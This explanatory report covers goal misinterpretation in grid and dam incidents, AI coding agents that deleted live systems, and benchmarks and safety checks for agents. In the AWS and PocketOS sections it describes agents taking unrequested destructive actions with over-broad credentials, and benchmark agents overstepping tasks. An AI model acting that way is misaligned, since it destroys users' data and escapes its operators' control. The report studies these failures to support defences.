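On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost their entire grid supply within about 90 seconds. The blackout affected around 55 million people, according to Bialek (2026). Power was out for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. The immediate cause was high voltage. Power plants disconnect when voltage goes above a set level, and each disconnection raised the voltage further for the remaining plants.

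Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power. Spain's conventional plants were supposed to do this as the voltage required. Renewable plants had a simpler instruction, which Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the Spanish system operator, traces to a royal decree of 2014. They kept a fixed power factor, meaning a constant ratio between reactive and real power. The two kinds of control differ as follows:

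fixed power factor: Q = kP

voltage control: Q = m(V − V₀)

Here Q is the reactive power the plant absorbs, P is its output, V is the voltage at the plant, V₀ is its target voltage, and the constants k and m are settings. If k is 0.2, a solar farm producing 100 MW absorbs 20 units of reactive power. When its output falls to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10, even if the voltage is already too high. Under voltage control, it would absorb more as the voltage rose, up to the limit of its equipment.

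That difference mattered just after 12:32, when large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the European expert report. With k at 0.2, this reduction would have removed 100 units of absorption while the voltage was rising. Less than a minute later, a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Another 1,655 MW followed within about 20 seconds.

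The expert panel therefore found two faults with the fixed ratio. Plants that used it didn't respond to rising voltage, and any drop in their output made the rise steeper. But the panel gives no figure for how much of the blackout this explains. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's own briefing from the association of European system operators, presents it as one of several causes that combined. Only some of the others were incomplete instructions:

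| Weakness the panel found | Was the instruction incomplete? |
|---|---|
| Renewable plants kept a fixed ratio | Yes. It left out the voltage |
| Conventional plants gave too little voltage support | Partly. The rule didn't say how fast to respond and had no financial penalty, but some plants also fell short of what it did say |
| Some plants disconnected at too low a voltage | No. Their settings broke the rules |
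| Staff had to connect voltage-lowering equipment by hand | No. The process was too slow |
| Spain allowed up to 435 kV on lines where most of Europe stops at 420 | No. The limit was exact, but some plants could disconnect at the same 435 kV |

The panel's simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Renewable plants were one possible source of that capacity. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by the British energy research centre UKERC, argues that these plants were capable of controlling voltage but weren't required to. Giving them a voltage target would probably have made the blackout less likely, but it may not have been enough. A plant can't absorb reactive power after it disconnects, so the target would have had to keep voltage below the levels at which the first few plants disconnected. Some of them disconnected at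 lower voltages than the rules allowed.

The plants' owners followed the rule, and solar industry associations quoted by Strategic Energy say that renewables "were not legally allowed" to help control voltage. According to UKERC, Red Eléctrica had already identified the gap in the rule and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change. The regulator approved the change on 12 June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout.

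Red Eléctrica had scheduled conventional plants to control voltage that day, and some of them underperformed. In its defence, Red Eléctrica (2025) cites this and argues that reactors, the equipment its staff connect by hand to lower voltage, can't make up for plants that fail to respond. The panel found that about 42% of the reactors' capacity was unconnected at 12:32. Staff had switched some of it off minutes earlier, when voltage was low, and had no time to reconnect it. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* notes that Red Eléctrica, which had a seat on the panel, still denied any wrongdoing after the final report. The panel doesn't assign liability.

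Two other responses that day had a narrow aim. Half an hour before the collapse, power had begun to swing back and forth across the European grid. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure to calm the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. This calmed the swings but also raised the voltage in Spain. Then, during the collapse, relays automatically cut off customers because frequency was falling. The relays worked as intended, but they were designed for a shortage of generation. Losing demand tends to push voltage up, as happened with the Virginian data centres, so cutting off customers was a poor remedy for a problem that began with high voltage.

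### Wivenhoe Dam: which lake level counts?

The engineers at Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, had the most carefully written goal of the four. A flood manual ranked their objectives. They had to put protecting the dam and preventing flooding in the city ahead of keeping rural bridges open, according to *Court finds dam operators liable for causing the Brisbane floods*, a note by the law firm Barry Nilsson. In January 2011, after days of heavy rain, they released a large volume of water. This water, together with rain in the rest of the river's catchment, flooded homes and businesses downstream. Nearly 7,000 people and organisations later joined a claim for damages.

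A ranking of objectives doesn't specify when one of them is in danger. The lawyers and experts in *Rodriguez & Sons v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Auth* (2019) argued over whether the manual referred to the lake's actual level or its forecast level. They also disagreed about whether the engineers could release water while the lake was below its full supply level, the top of the drinking water store.

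Suppose a dam can hold 100 gigalitres of floodwater and already holds 40. The river below can carry 20 gigalitres a day without flooding the city, but any release closes the rural bridges. Forecasters expect another 90 gigalitres to flow in over the next two days. An engineer who goes by the current level sees 60 gigalitres of free space, keeps the bridges open and releases nothing until the second day. By then, releasing 20 gigalitres would still leave 40 + 90 − 20 = 110 in the lake, 10 more than it can hold, so the engineer has to release more than the river can carry and the city floods. An engineer who goes by the forecast releases 20 gigalitres on both days, which leaves 90 in the lake and avoids flooding the city.

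Both engineers put the city ahead of the bridges. Their different readings change the outcome for the city only in a medium-sized flood, between 80 and 100 gigalitres. If less than 80 arrive, both keep the city dry, but the one who trusted the forecast closes the bridges unnecessarily. If more than 100 arrive, the city floods either way.

People still dispute which kind of flood Brisbane had in 2011. The Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry concluded in 2012 that the engineers had not followed the manual during part of the weekend before the flood, but its hydrology expert thought they had come close to the best result possible under the manual. In 2019, a judge in New South Wales sided with the flood victims, finding that the engineers had been negligent and that the three bodies responsible for them were liable: the dam's owner Seqwater, the contractor SunWater and the state of Queensland.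 Two of the four engineers worked for Seqwater (Maurice Blackburn, 2019).

Green Career's *Court rejects dam appeal* puts the award at almost 900 million Australian dollars and reports that the engineers who, in the judge's view, departed from the manual had helped to develop it. If people who worked on the manual can disagree with a court about what it requires, someone unfamiliar with the dam would have little chance of interpreting it with confidence.

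Seqwater and SunWater both appealed, according to Maurice Blackburn. In 2021 SunWater agreed to pay $440 million in a settlement that also included the state, leaving Seqwater as the only appellant. The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling against Seqwater that September, so the engineers' defence prevailed, but the settlement had already been approved. The Australian Water Association's *NSW Supreme Court overturns initial Brisbane Flood class action decision* summarises the 324-page appeal decision for engineers.

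The appeal doesn't show that the manual was clear, or that no other schedule of releases would have kept more homes dry. A court in a negligence case decides whether professionals met the legal standard, and an engineer can meet that standard while choosing the worse of two reasonable readings of the manual. One of the issues on appeal was whether the standard was lower for a public authority, according to Crown Law's *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)*.

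A clearer manual would at least have settled the argument about which level to use. It might also have reduced the flood, if the flood was a size where timing matters. But if the manual had required the engineers to follow the forecast, they would sometimes have closed bridges or given up drinking water when the predicted rain didn't come.

### Would AI have supplied the missing piece?

People and fixed rules determined the actions in all four cases, so the cases are not evidence of how often an AI system would misread a goal. They are also a biased sample, because inquiries investigate disasters and near misses. Operators act on incomplete goals every day and usually fill the gaps without anyone noticing.

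The cases are more useful for showing what a better interpreter could have done, because each lacked something different. Texas mostly lacked information. A language model would probably have taken into account that gas-fired plants need gas, and it might have raised the question of whether any gas sites were on the circuits about to lose power, but nobody had a complete answer. An optimiser would have done no better if its data listed a gas compressor as an ordinary industrial customer, and it might have cut power to the compressor first if it estimated a small loss to that customer.

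The data centres had no incentive to protect the grid. A controller trained there with a reward for keeping the computers running would probably learn to disconnect from the grid at the first sign of trouble, since backup power is cheap compared with an interruption and the reward doesn't include the effect on other customers. A more capable controller might disconnect sooner than the counting rule did. Preventing this would require a term for the grid in the controller's reward, or a limit set by the system operator.

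The instruction to Spain's renewable plants was quite clear, and an AI controller that followed it would have kept the same fixed ratio as the existing controls. A controller that inferred the rule's purpose and regulated voltage instead might have helped that day, but it would have departed from a legal requirement without permission. It would also have made the plants harder to predict for the system operator, which planned on them behaving as the decree specified. In this case, changing the rule sooner would have been a better remedy.

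Wivenhoe was the only case where the dispute was mainly about the meaning of words. Before the wet season, a language model could have flagged that "level" had two possible meanings in the manual. This would have been useful and taken little effort. During the flood, the model could have applied one meaning consistently on every shift, but it would have had no better basis than the engineers for deciding which meaning was right.

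One risk from Virginia carries over fairly directly to AI. About 1,260 MW left the grid at the same instant because many separate sites were following similar rules. Copies of one AI model, working for many owners, could also make the same choice at the same moment. If each copy monitored only its own site, as the data centres' controls did, it could judge its decision a success.

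## What have AI agents done with loosely worded tasks on live systems?

None of those four cases involved AI. As of early December 2026, there also seems to be no public report of an AI system causing an electricity, water or gas outage by misreading a goal. The closest cases come from cloud computing, where agents have deleted live databases and services while working on smaller tasks.

### What is in the incident records?

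The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July (2026) lists 148 newly added incidents, including a robotaxi on light-rail tracks, fake investment adverts and court filings with invented quotations. None involved a loss of electricity, water or gas. The physical incidents in Atherton's roundup for February to April (2026) mostly involve vehicles, robots and clinical systems. Researchers coded about 100 older incidents by sector for the database's *CSETv0*. Ten affected transport and four affected healthcare, but energy and water are not among the five sectors shown.

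The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a larger monitor based on news articles, which listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards by September 2026. Among its energy entries, *AI Data Center Power Surge Threatens US Grid Stability and Consumer Costs* (2026) is about how much electricity data centres use. *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes hackers using AI-written code against energy and water systems, but they intended harm, so this isn't a case of a misread goal.

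News reports can also blame AI too quickly. After a fault grounded flights across the United States in November 2026, the homeland security secretary suggested that AI was behind a series of outages. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI* that the secretary's source was "one guy in the tech industry". The transport secretary had already blamed a contractor. In *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*, Edwards attributes the grounding to unstable legacy equipment.

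The lack of a grid case is only weak evidence of safety. Few language models, if any, choose settings on live grids, so there would be few failures even if the models were bad at it. Companies may also keep failures secret. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, found that telecoms companies are often reluctant to disclose AI incidents and that most countries don't require them to. The EU's AI Act does require reports, but for infrastructure the threshold is a "serious and irreversible disruption", so a blackout that operators fixed within hours might not count.

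Exposure is probably growing, too. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. New York's regulators cited a "growing dependency" when they opened their audit of AI use by gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*).

### Who was to blame for the AWS outage?

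In mid-December 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, lost access to one of its tools for about 13 hours. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to the system, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the computing resources and settings that the service runs on.

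Amazon disputes this account and blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, so the outage was "not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon also calls the newspaper's claim of a second AI-related outage "entirely false".

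Both accounts can be true. Amazon explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, while the newspaper's sources describe why it did. In its statement, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro chose to delete it. Amazon is right that a person or an ordinary script with the same role could have done the same damage. But a script deletes only what somebody wrote it to delete, whereas an agent can decide partway through a job to delete something nobody had considered deleting.

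The sources are anonymous, Amazon has a product to defend, and neither side has published what the engineers asked Kiro to do. The closest available description is an employee's remark, quoted in PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI*, that they let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention". If the request was no more specific than that, it didn't include a requirement to keep the service running during the repair, so deleting and rebuilding could have seemed a reasonable solution.

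Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, according to Capacity's *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools* (2026). So either someone changed that setting, someone approved the deletion, or the default failed. It is unclear from the accounts which of these happened. The excessive access is well established because Amazon admits it, but Kiro's bad judgement is only likely.

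*Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an AI-written summary in the OECD's monitor, calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized", but Amazon says the problem was a role that granted too many permissions.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The second case is better documented because both PocketOS and its hosting company published accounts. PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live production database that customers relied on.

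In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, in effect a disk. It used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it worked for everything in the company's account with Railway, the hosting company. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups.

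Customers arrived to collect their cars the next morning, and the rental businesses had no record of bookings from the previous three months. Crane restored an old backup and spent the day helping them rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway later recovered the data from its own offsite copies. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, another AI-written OECD summary, reports a 30-hour outage, but Crane's figure of 30 hours was how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then the rental businesses were operating again, with gaps in their records.

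Crane and Abdelwahab agree that nobody asked the agent to delete anything. Crane says every Railway token has full powers, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including some limited to one project. Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work needed.

The agent's judgement and its permissions both failed here. The database would not have been deleted if the token had worked only for web addresses, or if the agent had stopped to ask about the credentials.

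The agent had also been given written rules. When Crane asked it for an explanation, it quoted a rule against destructive "git commands" unless the user requests them. Git is a tool that tracks versions of code, so a literal reading of the rule doesn't cover deleting a disk. The agent still treated the deletion as a violation and attributed it to a guess that the effect "would be scoped to staging only". A model's later explanation of its actions isn't a reliable record of what caused them, although this one fits the events.

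More careful wording might not have helped. The task was already about staging, and if the agent's explanation is right, it wrongly assumed the volume was part of staging. An instruction to stay in staging wouldn't have corrected that mistake, but checking what the volume contained could have.

Other reports describe similar incidents. Atherton's roundup for February to April includes an agent that reportedly erased a user's whole drive while trying to clear a project's temporary files. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, an unverified forum post by johanstivenrengifo, a Railway customer says that an agent asked to analyse a connection error replaced the database with an empty one. These reports can't be used to estimate how often agents overstep, because nobody counts the similar tasks that went well.

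### How often do agents guess?

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured this in July with 69 routine tasks, such as deleting an old code branch, undoing a release or silencing an alarm. They based each task on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. They then wrote one exact instruction for each task and derived 31 variants by changing three things:

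- how clearly it stated the action (four levels)
- how precisely it identified the object, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects (four levels)
- whether it placed the work on a contained system or on a shared or live one (two levels)

That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 instructions per task and 2,208 in total. Within each task, only the wording changed, while the simulated system and the correct action stayed the same. The agents could run commands without approval, and a program compared the system before and after each run. An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong object or did something broader or more destructive than the task required.

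| Agent software and model | Did only what was intended | Overstepped | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

In most of the remaining runs, the agent refused, stopped after making a plan or ended without a useful answer. Agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's headline figure of 55.8% to 67.8% covers only the runs in which they acted.

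Even these lower rates depend on the mix of instructions and the models used. Three quarters of the instructions left the object at least partly unclear, so an operator who usually named the exact object would see fewer errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and newer ones may do better. But PocketOS was using Anthropic's flagship model of the time, so using a larger model doesn't rule out such errors.

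Naming the exact object helped most. Of the runs in which an agent acted, 67.9% were fully correct when the instruction named the exact object, compared with 8.6% when the reference was vaguest. Agents can't reliably pick the right object when several fit the description, so runs with the vaguest references mainly test whether agents stop and ask. They still acted in 59.5% of those runs. Stating the action more clearly helped less, raising the correct share from 29.4% to 50.9%.

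Agents acted almost as often on systems described as shared or live (64.0% of runs) as on those described as contained (65.5%). This comparison may understate their caution, because only the wording signalled the danger, and an agent that inspected the simulated system would have found no difference between the two cases.

### When is it worth asking?

Ji and colleagues recommend agent software with a built-in way to ask the user questions, but their results give this only limited support. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in its maker's own software as in OpenCode, yet it overstepped about as often (32.6% against 32.2%) and completed fewer tasks correctly. The extra questions seem to have replaced plans and correct actions rather than bad guesses. Each run also ended when the agent asked a question, so the results don't show what it would have done with an answer.

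Whether to ask should depend on the stakes. If q is the chance that a guess is right, H the harm if it is wrong and c the cost of asking, guessing is worthwhile only when

(1 − q)H < c

Suppose one line in the two-plant city is out for repair, the other carries 60 MW, and an operator tells an agent to "disconnect the faulty line". If the agent disconnects the working line, the city loses 60 MW, which costs about $2.1 million an hour at Brattle's $35,685 per MWh. If asking the operator takes $2 of their time, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of error is below about one in a million. For a file that would cost $20 to recreate, guessing is worthwhile up to a 10% chance of error. An agent that acts without asking almost equally often in both cases is therefore asking too often about files or too rarely about power lines.

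But an agent can't ask about everything. At the NESO control room's pace of one action every 13 seconds, an agent that asked as often as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in OpenCode would send the operators a question about every 34 seconds. The rate should be lower in practice, because real instructions would be clearer than the test's. But people also stop paying attention when they are asked too often. Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its requests for permission. A question like "Which of these two lines do you mean?" is safer than "May I continue?", because the operator can't answer it with a reflexive yes.

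### Which findings apply to power grids?

Hochstein (2026) argues in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that putting an agent on call for a cloud service is already a kind of control-system automation, because the agent acts to keep a system healthy. An agent in a grid control room would have the same job, but the error rates from these tests wouldn't apply directly to it.

The finding about exact names probably applies to power grids, because lines and generators have unique identifiers that an operator can use instead of phrases like "the faulty line". Exact names don't help with a goal such as "keep costs down without risking supply", which names no equipment and leaves the trade-off open. Ji and colleagues tested unclear actions, objects and levels of danger, but not unclear amounts, so we can't use their results to predict whether an agent would run plant A at 60 or 100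 MW.

Narrow permissions have the same limitation. They could have prevented the PocketOS deletion because the agent had no legitimate need to delete that volume. But an agent that dispatches plant A needs permission to change its output, and both 60 and 100 MW are within the plant's range. A limit of 60 MW would prevent the mistake, but a person would have to interpret the goal first to set that limit.

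In the study, agents did worst on shared systems such as traffic routing and capacity settings, where a change affects more than the named object. They acted more broadly than necessary in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77.2% on infrastructure tasks, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% elsewhere. The 77.2% figure comes from a small group of tasks (Ji and colleagues list seven but count three when discussing limitations). A power grid is even more tightly shared, since disconnecting one line changes the flows on others. These percentages don't predict errors on a grid, though, because the flows change even when the agent chooses the right line. Whether switching off a line is dangerous also depends on the flows at that moment, which can't be determined from the command alone.

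The biggest difference between cloud hosting and a power grid is in what people can undo. Railway now waits 48 hours before permanently erasing a volume deleted through its programming interface, according to its *Changelog #0288* (2026). The delay works because customers rarely need a deletion to take effect immediately. A grid operator can't delay a dispatch instruction for two days, because the demand it was meant to meet will have passed.

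Many grid actions can be reversed for a while. If an agent raises plant A from 60 to 100 MW, an operator can lower it again at the next dispatch, and no harm is done unless a line fails before then. If one line fails and a relay disconnects the other line, the operator can eventually restore power, but customers will already have spent hours without it. A relay can act in less than the nine seconds that the agent at PocketOS took.

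### What is Gartner's forecast based on?

Gartner (2026), a consultancy, expects a badly configured AI system to shut down critical national infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. The public announcement gives no data, probability or past case to support this, but refers clients to a fuller report.

In Gartner's main example, which is hypothetical, a predictive model mistakes demand for instability and cuts off whole regions. That could happen if somebody connected such a model directly to the switches. Gartner also says that modern grids rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time. This overstates AI's role, since the governors and automatic generation control that do this balancing mostly follow fixed rules.

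The forecast also covers much more than misread goals. Wam Voster, the Gartner analyst quoted in the announcement, warns of "a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal", neither of which requires AI. In the two-plant city, an ordinary optimiser would run plant A at 100 MW if somebody typed a penalty price of $3.10 instead of $31.

For Gartner's forecast to be more likely than not to come true, each of the G20's 19 individual countries would need about a 1.2% chance per year of an AI-caused national shutdown from 2026 through 2028, assuming the risk is the same everywhere. That is roughly one shutdown per country every 80 years. Such a rate isn't impossible as AI spreads, but Gartner offers no public evidence for it. The announcement also doesn't specify how large an outage must be or how long it must last, so people could still disagree at the end of 2028 about whether the forecast came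 true.

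## Which checks catch a wrong translation before it does harm?

A mistyped penalty price that leaves plant A at 100 MW is fairly easy to catch, because a simulated line failure shows the overload. A dispatch that works but isn't what the operator wanted is harder to catch. Suppose plant A is supplying the city alone, and an operator tells an agent to "cut emissions without risking supply". The agent could run A at 60 MW and B at 40 MW, which emits 70 tonnes of carbon dioxide and costs $3,200 an hour, or run B alone at 100 MW, which emits 40 tonnes and costs $5,000 an hour. Both dispatches satisfy N-1 security, and no calculation about the grid can show which one the operator meant.

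Before a command takes effect, a system can ask a question, read the goal back, restrict the available commands, simulate the result and have the device refuse values outside fixed limits. Afterwards, it can monitor the outcome and reverse the action. Telecoms engineers have a plan that combines most of these steps into one process.

### Declaring outcomes in telecoms

In intent-based networking, an operator declares an outcome and software works out how to configure the network. *Intent-Based Networking* (RFC 9315; Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022) defines intent as goals and outcomes stated "without specifying how to achieve or implement them". It comes from a research group and is not a formal standard. Keeping one customer's traffic off a particular vendor's equipment, even if service suffers, counts as intent, while giving an interface an IP address is configuration.

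Another of their examples is to use as much of the network's capacity as possible, even if service gets worse, unless it falls 20% or more below its historical average. Unlike "cut emissions", this goal includes a trade-off and a limit. But a third example calls for extra data whenever delays fluctuate "significantly", and the system has to decide what counts as significant.

Clemm and colleagues describe the process as "one touch but not one shot". The operator states the goal once, but the system may come back with questions and a refined version for the operator to approve. It then translates the approved goal into settings, sends them to the devices and keeps comparing the network's behaviour with the goal.

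Language models can now do much of the translation. *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury, 2026) tested ten small open models on 716 requests to place a piece of software on a six-computer cluster. Models were graded by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model omits a requirement or adds a wrong one. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, the four models from the two best families scored 0.92 to 1.00 on requirements with a stated number, such as at least 4 processor cores. They scored 0.69 to 0.74 when they had to find the number in the network's current data, as in "the lowest memory utilization". An ordinary program could look that number up, and Ahmed and colleagues recommend adding such a check.

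The models should have rejected 195 of the 716 requests, which were ambiguous, contradictory, garbled or impossible to serve. The best set-up rejected 191 of them, but across all models and prompts, 43% of the answers to these requests contained settings. Most often, the model kept one readable part of the request, such as where to put the software, and silently dropped the rest. A model that did this with "cut emissions without risking supply" might cut emissions and ignore the risk to supply.

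The models were less careful in screening requests that had been reworded the way a busy operator might write them. Rejection rates fell in 15 of the 16 set-ups that Ahmed and colleagues retested, by up to 18.8 percentage points. Translating one request at a time took at most 0.8 to 3.2 seconds in 95% of cases without reasoning, depending on the model, and at most 2 to 20 seconds with it.

### Asking a question first

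The simplest way to get a system to ask for missing details is to have ordinary code, rather than the language model, determine when to ask. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) does this for an agent that studies whether a new power plant or large customer can connect to the grid. The code first checks that the request names a node, a size in megawatts and a type of connection. If one is missing, it returns a standard question. After Shamseldein tightened this rule, the system correctly handled all five test requests with no node, up from none, and all five with no size, up from two.

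The stricter rule also led to unnecessary questions. In a run of 50 requests, the system mishandled 5 of the 16 that were complete, mostly because it asked for details it didn't need. It took about 16 seconds per request, which is fast enough for a connection study but longer than the 13 seconds between actions in NESO's control room. The rule also catches a missing detail only if somebody has defined a field for it. For example, a form that required an aim and a restriction would accept "cut emissions without risking supply" as complete.

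Agents rarely ask for clarification when the choice is left to them. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks, such as setting file permissions, and made the goal, background information or restrictions vague or removed them. It tested five models in four agent programs. Agents asked a question in about 10% of the unclear runs in three of the programs and in 27% in the fourth.

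When the instructions left out the restrictions, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but they broke a restriction in every task they finished. The grading is harsh, since an agent could hardly have known all of the restrictions without asking.

Huang and colleagues then estimated how much answering the agents' questions could raise success. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they substituted that agent's average result under full instructions. Success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% where the restrictions were missing. An agent without a goal gets stuck and so has a reason to ask, but it can keep working when a restriction is missing.

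Telling a model to ask more questions isn't enough. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models told to do this either asked about every request or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that as models asked more questions in programming tasks, performance often levelled off or fell, while the burden on the user grew.

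A system could instead ask when its own translations disagree. Alsamarneh and Alhussein (2026), in *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation*, had a model translate each request K times and measured the spread:

U = −Σ p(c) log p(c) / log K

Here p(c) is the share of translations that came out as c. U is 0 if all translations agree and 1 if they all differ. If three of five translations of the emissions request gave A = 60 and two gave A = 0, U would be about 0.42.

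The test used 198 requests for setting up a network switch. Holding back the translations with the highest U left a lower error rate among the rest than holding back the same number at random. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, the reduction was 26% to 45%, depending on how much context the model had. Five translations per request worked nearly as well as thirty. The model's uncertainty about individual words also helps to choose which question to ask, because uncertainty about a value suggests a missing number, and about a command word, a misread request.

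But if all five translations gave A = 60, U would be zero even if the operator wanted A = 0. Alsamarneh and Alhussein acknowledge that their method can't detect errors the model makes consistently. Their model was small, and without extra context it got only about 20% of the translations exactly right.

### Showing the operator what the goal became

A better question might offer the operator two results to choose from. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) describes Clarify, a prototype that does this for lists of network traffic rules. A device applies the first rule that matches, so the order matters. If a list blocks all outside traffic and an operator asks for a rule that admits a contractor, the new rule works only if it is placed above the block.

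When a new rule could go in either of two positions, Clarify finds an example that would be treated differently in each and shows the operator both results to choose from. In the full method, each answer rules out half of the remaining positions, so placing a rule among 100 overlapping ones takes at most seven questions. The prototype can only add a rule at the top or bottom of the list, and Mondal and colleagues call it a toy demonstration. But the problem it addresses is common. They found overlapping rules in 69 of 237 access lists at a large cloud provider.

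For the two-plant city, the operator would choose between 70 tonnes at $3,200 an hour and 40 tonnes at $5,000. The operator can do this without knowing what was ambiguous about the request. Someone still has to make the system generate options that differ in the way that matters, since a choice between A = 60 and A = 59 would be useless.

A read-back shows the operator one interpretation to confirm. In Clarify, a language model writes a short specification of the new rule, the user checks it, and a separate program tests whether the rule matches the specification. *ClarifySTL* (2026), which turns plain English requirements into formal logic, combines a read-back with a question. It translates several candidate versions back into English, compares them with the original and asks the user about the differences.

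A read-back needs enough detail for the operator to tell the intended command from a wrong one. "Reduce emissions while maintaining secure supply" fits both dispatches, so the operator would approve either. A more useful read-back would be: "Plant A will run at 60 MW and plant B at 40 MW. This emits 70 tonnes and costs $3,200 an hour. It covers the loss of one line, but not both." The system should also generate the read-back from the command it is about to send. If a language model wrote it from the operator's request instead, it could match the request even when the command was wrong.

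Reading two or three lines might take ten seconds. PJM's operators could fit that into their two-minute review of a dispatch, but in NESO's control room it would take up most of the average gap between actions. A read-back is therefore more practical for changes of goal, which might happen a few times per shift, than for every instruction that follows.

### Simulation before release

After the operator approves the goal, software can check the commands against a restricted set of permitted actions, such as the two commands in the wildfire switching model. This check takes well under a millisecond and rejects anything malformed. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, August 2026) showed that it doesn't catch a bad action in the right format.

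TwinGridShield is a program that sits between an agent and the grid's controls. The agent may change a generator's output, open a line, cut part of the demand at a node or do nothing. The program first checks that the command names real equipment and that its numbers are in range. It then applies the command to a copy of the grid's current state, much as Grid-Agent does in its sandbox, and calculates the new power flows. The command goes out only if G = 1 in

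G(x, a) = 1[a is well formed] × 1[f(x, a) is in S]

where x is the grid's current state, a is the action, and f(x, a) is the state the model predicts afterwards. Each bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. S is the set of acceptable states, in which the grid is still in one piece, no line or generator is beyond its limits, and cuts to demand stay within a budget. If G = 0, the program does nothing to the grid and sends a person the list of limits that the command would have broken.

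Rafy tested this on a standard grid with 14 nodes, five generators and 20 branches (lines and transformers). The 1,000 proposed actions came from a random source instead of a language model. Half the trials simulated an agent misled by malicious text, and in these the source had an 84% chance of picking an unsafe action. In the other half it had a 6% chance. This produced 461 unsafe proposals, 421 of them in the trials that simulated a misled agent.

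The format check alone stopped none of them. A filter that searched for suspicious phrases let 210 of the 421 through. TwinGridShield stopped all 461 and blocked none of the safe actions. It took less than half a millisecond in 95% of cases.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the same model of the grid decided which actions were unsafe and which ones to block. Rafy says this shows only that the program follows its own rules, and treats a second experiment as the main test. In that one, the simulator's data about the grid were wrong:

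| Size of the error | Unsafe actions released when demand readings were off by up to this much | Unsafe actions released when real branch ratings were this far below the model's |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in the ratings did more damage than errors in demand because they all went in the same direction, whereas demand readings that were too high partly cancelled out those that were too low. The program blocked no safe actions in either case, which suggests it could be made more cautious.

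If a system misses that a heatwave warning means lower line ratings, it may also leave the old ratings in the simulator. The simulation would then contain the same mistake as the command, and the command would pass the check.

Rafy also simplified the physics by using the linear approximation, so the program can't detect voltage problems. Each test covers one action at one moment. The line ratings are invented because the standard test grid has none that would suit the experiment. Like Grid-Agent, the program doesn't simulate failures after the action, so it would release A = 100 in the two-plant city. Adding N-1 security to the 14-node test would take 25 more simulations, one for each branch and generator, which would add less than 5 milliseconds at the median time of 0.18 milliseconds per check. A real grid is far larger and would take longer.

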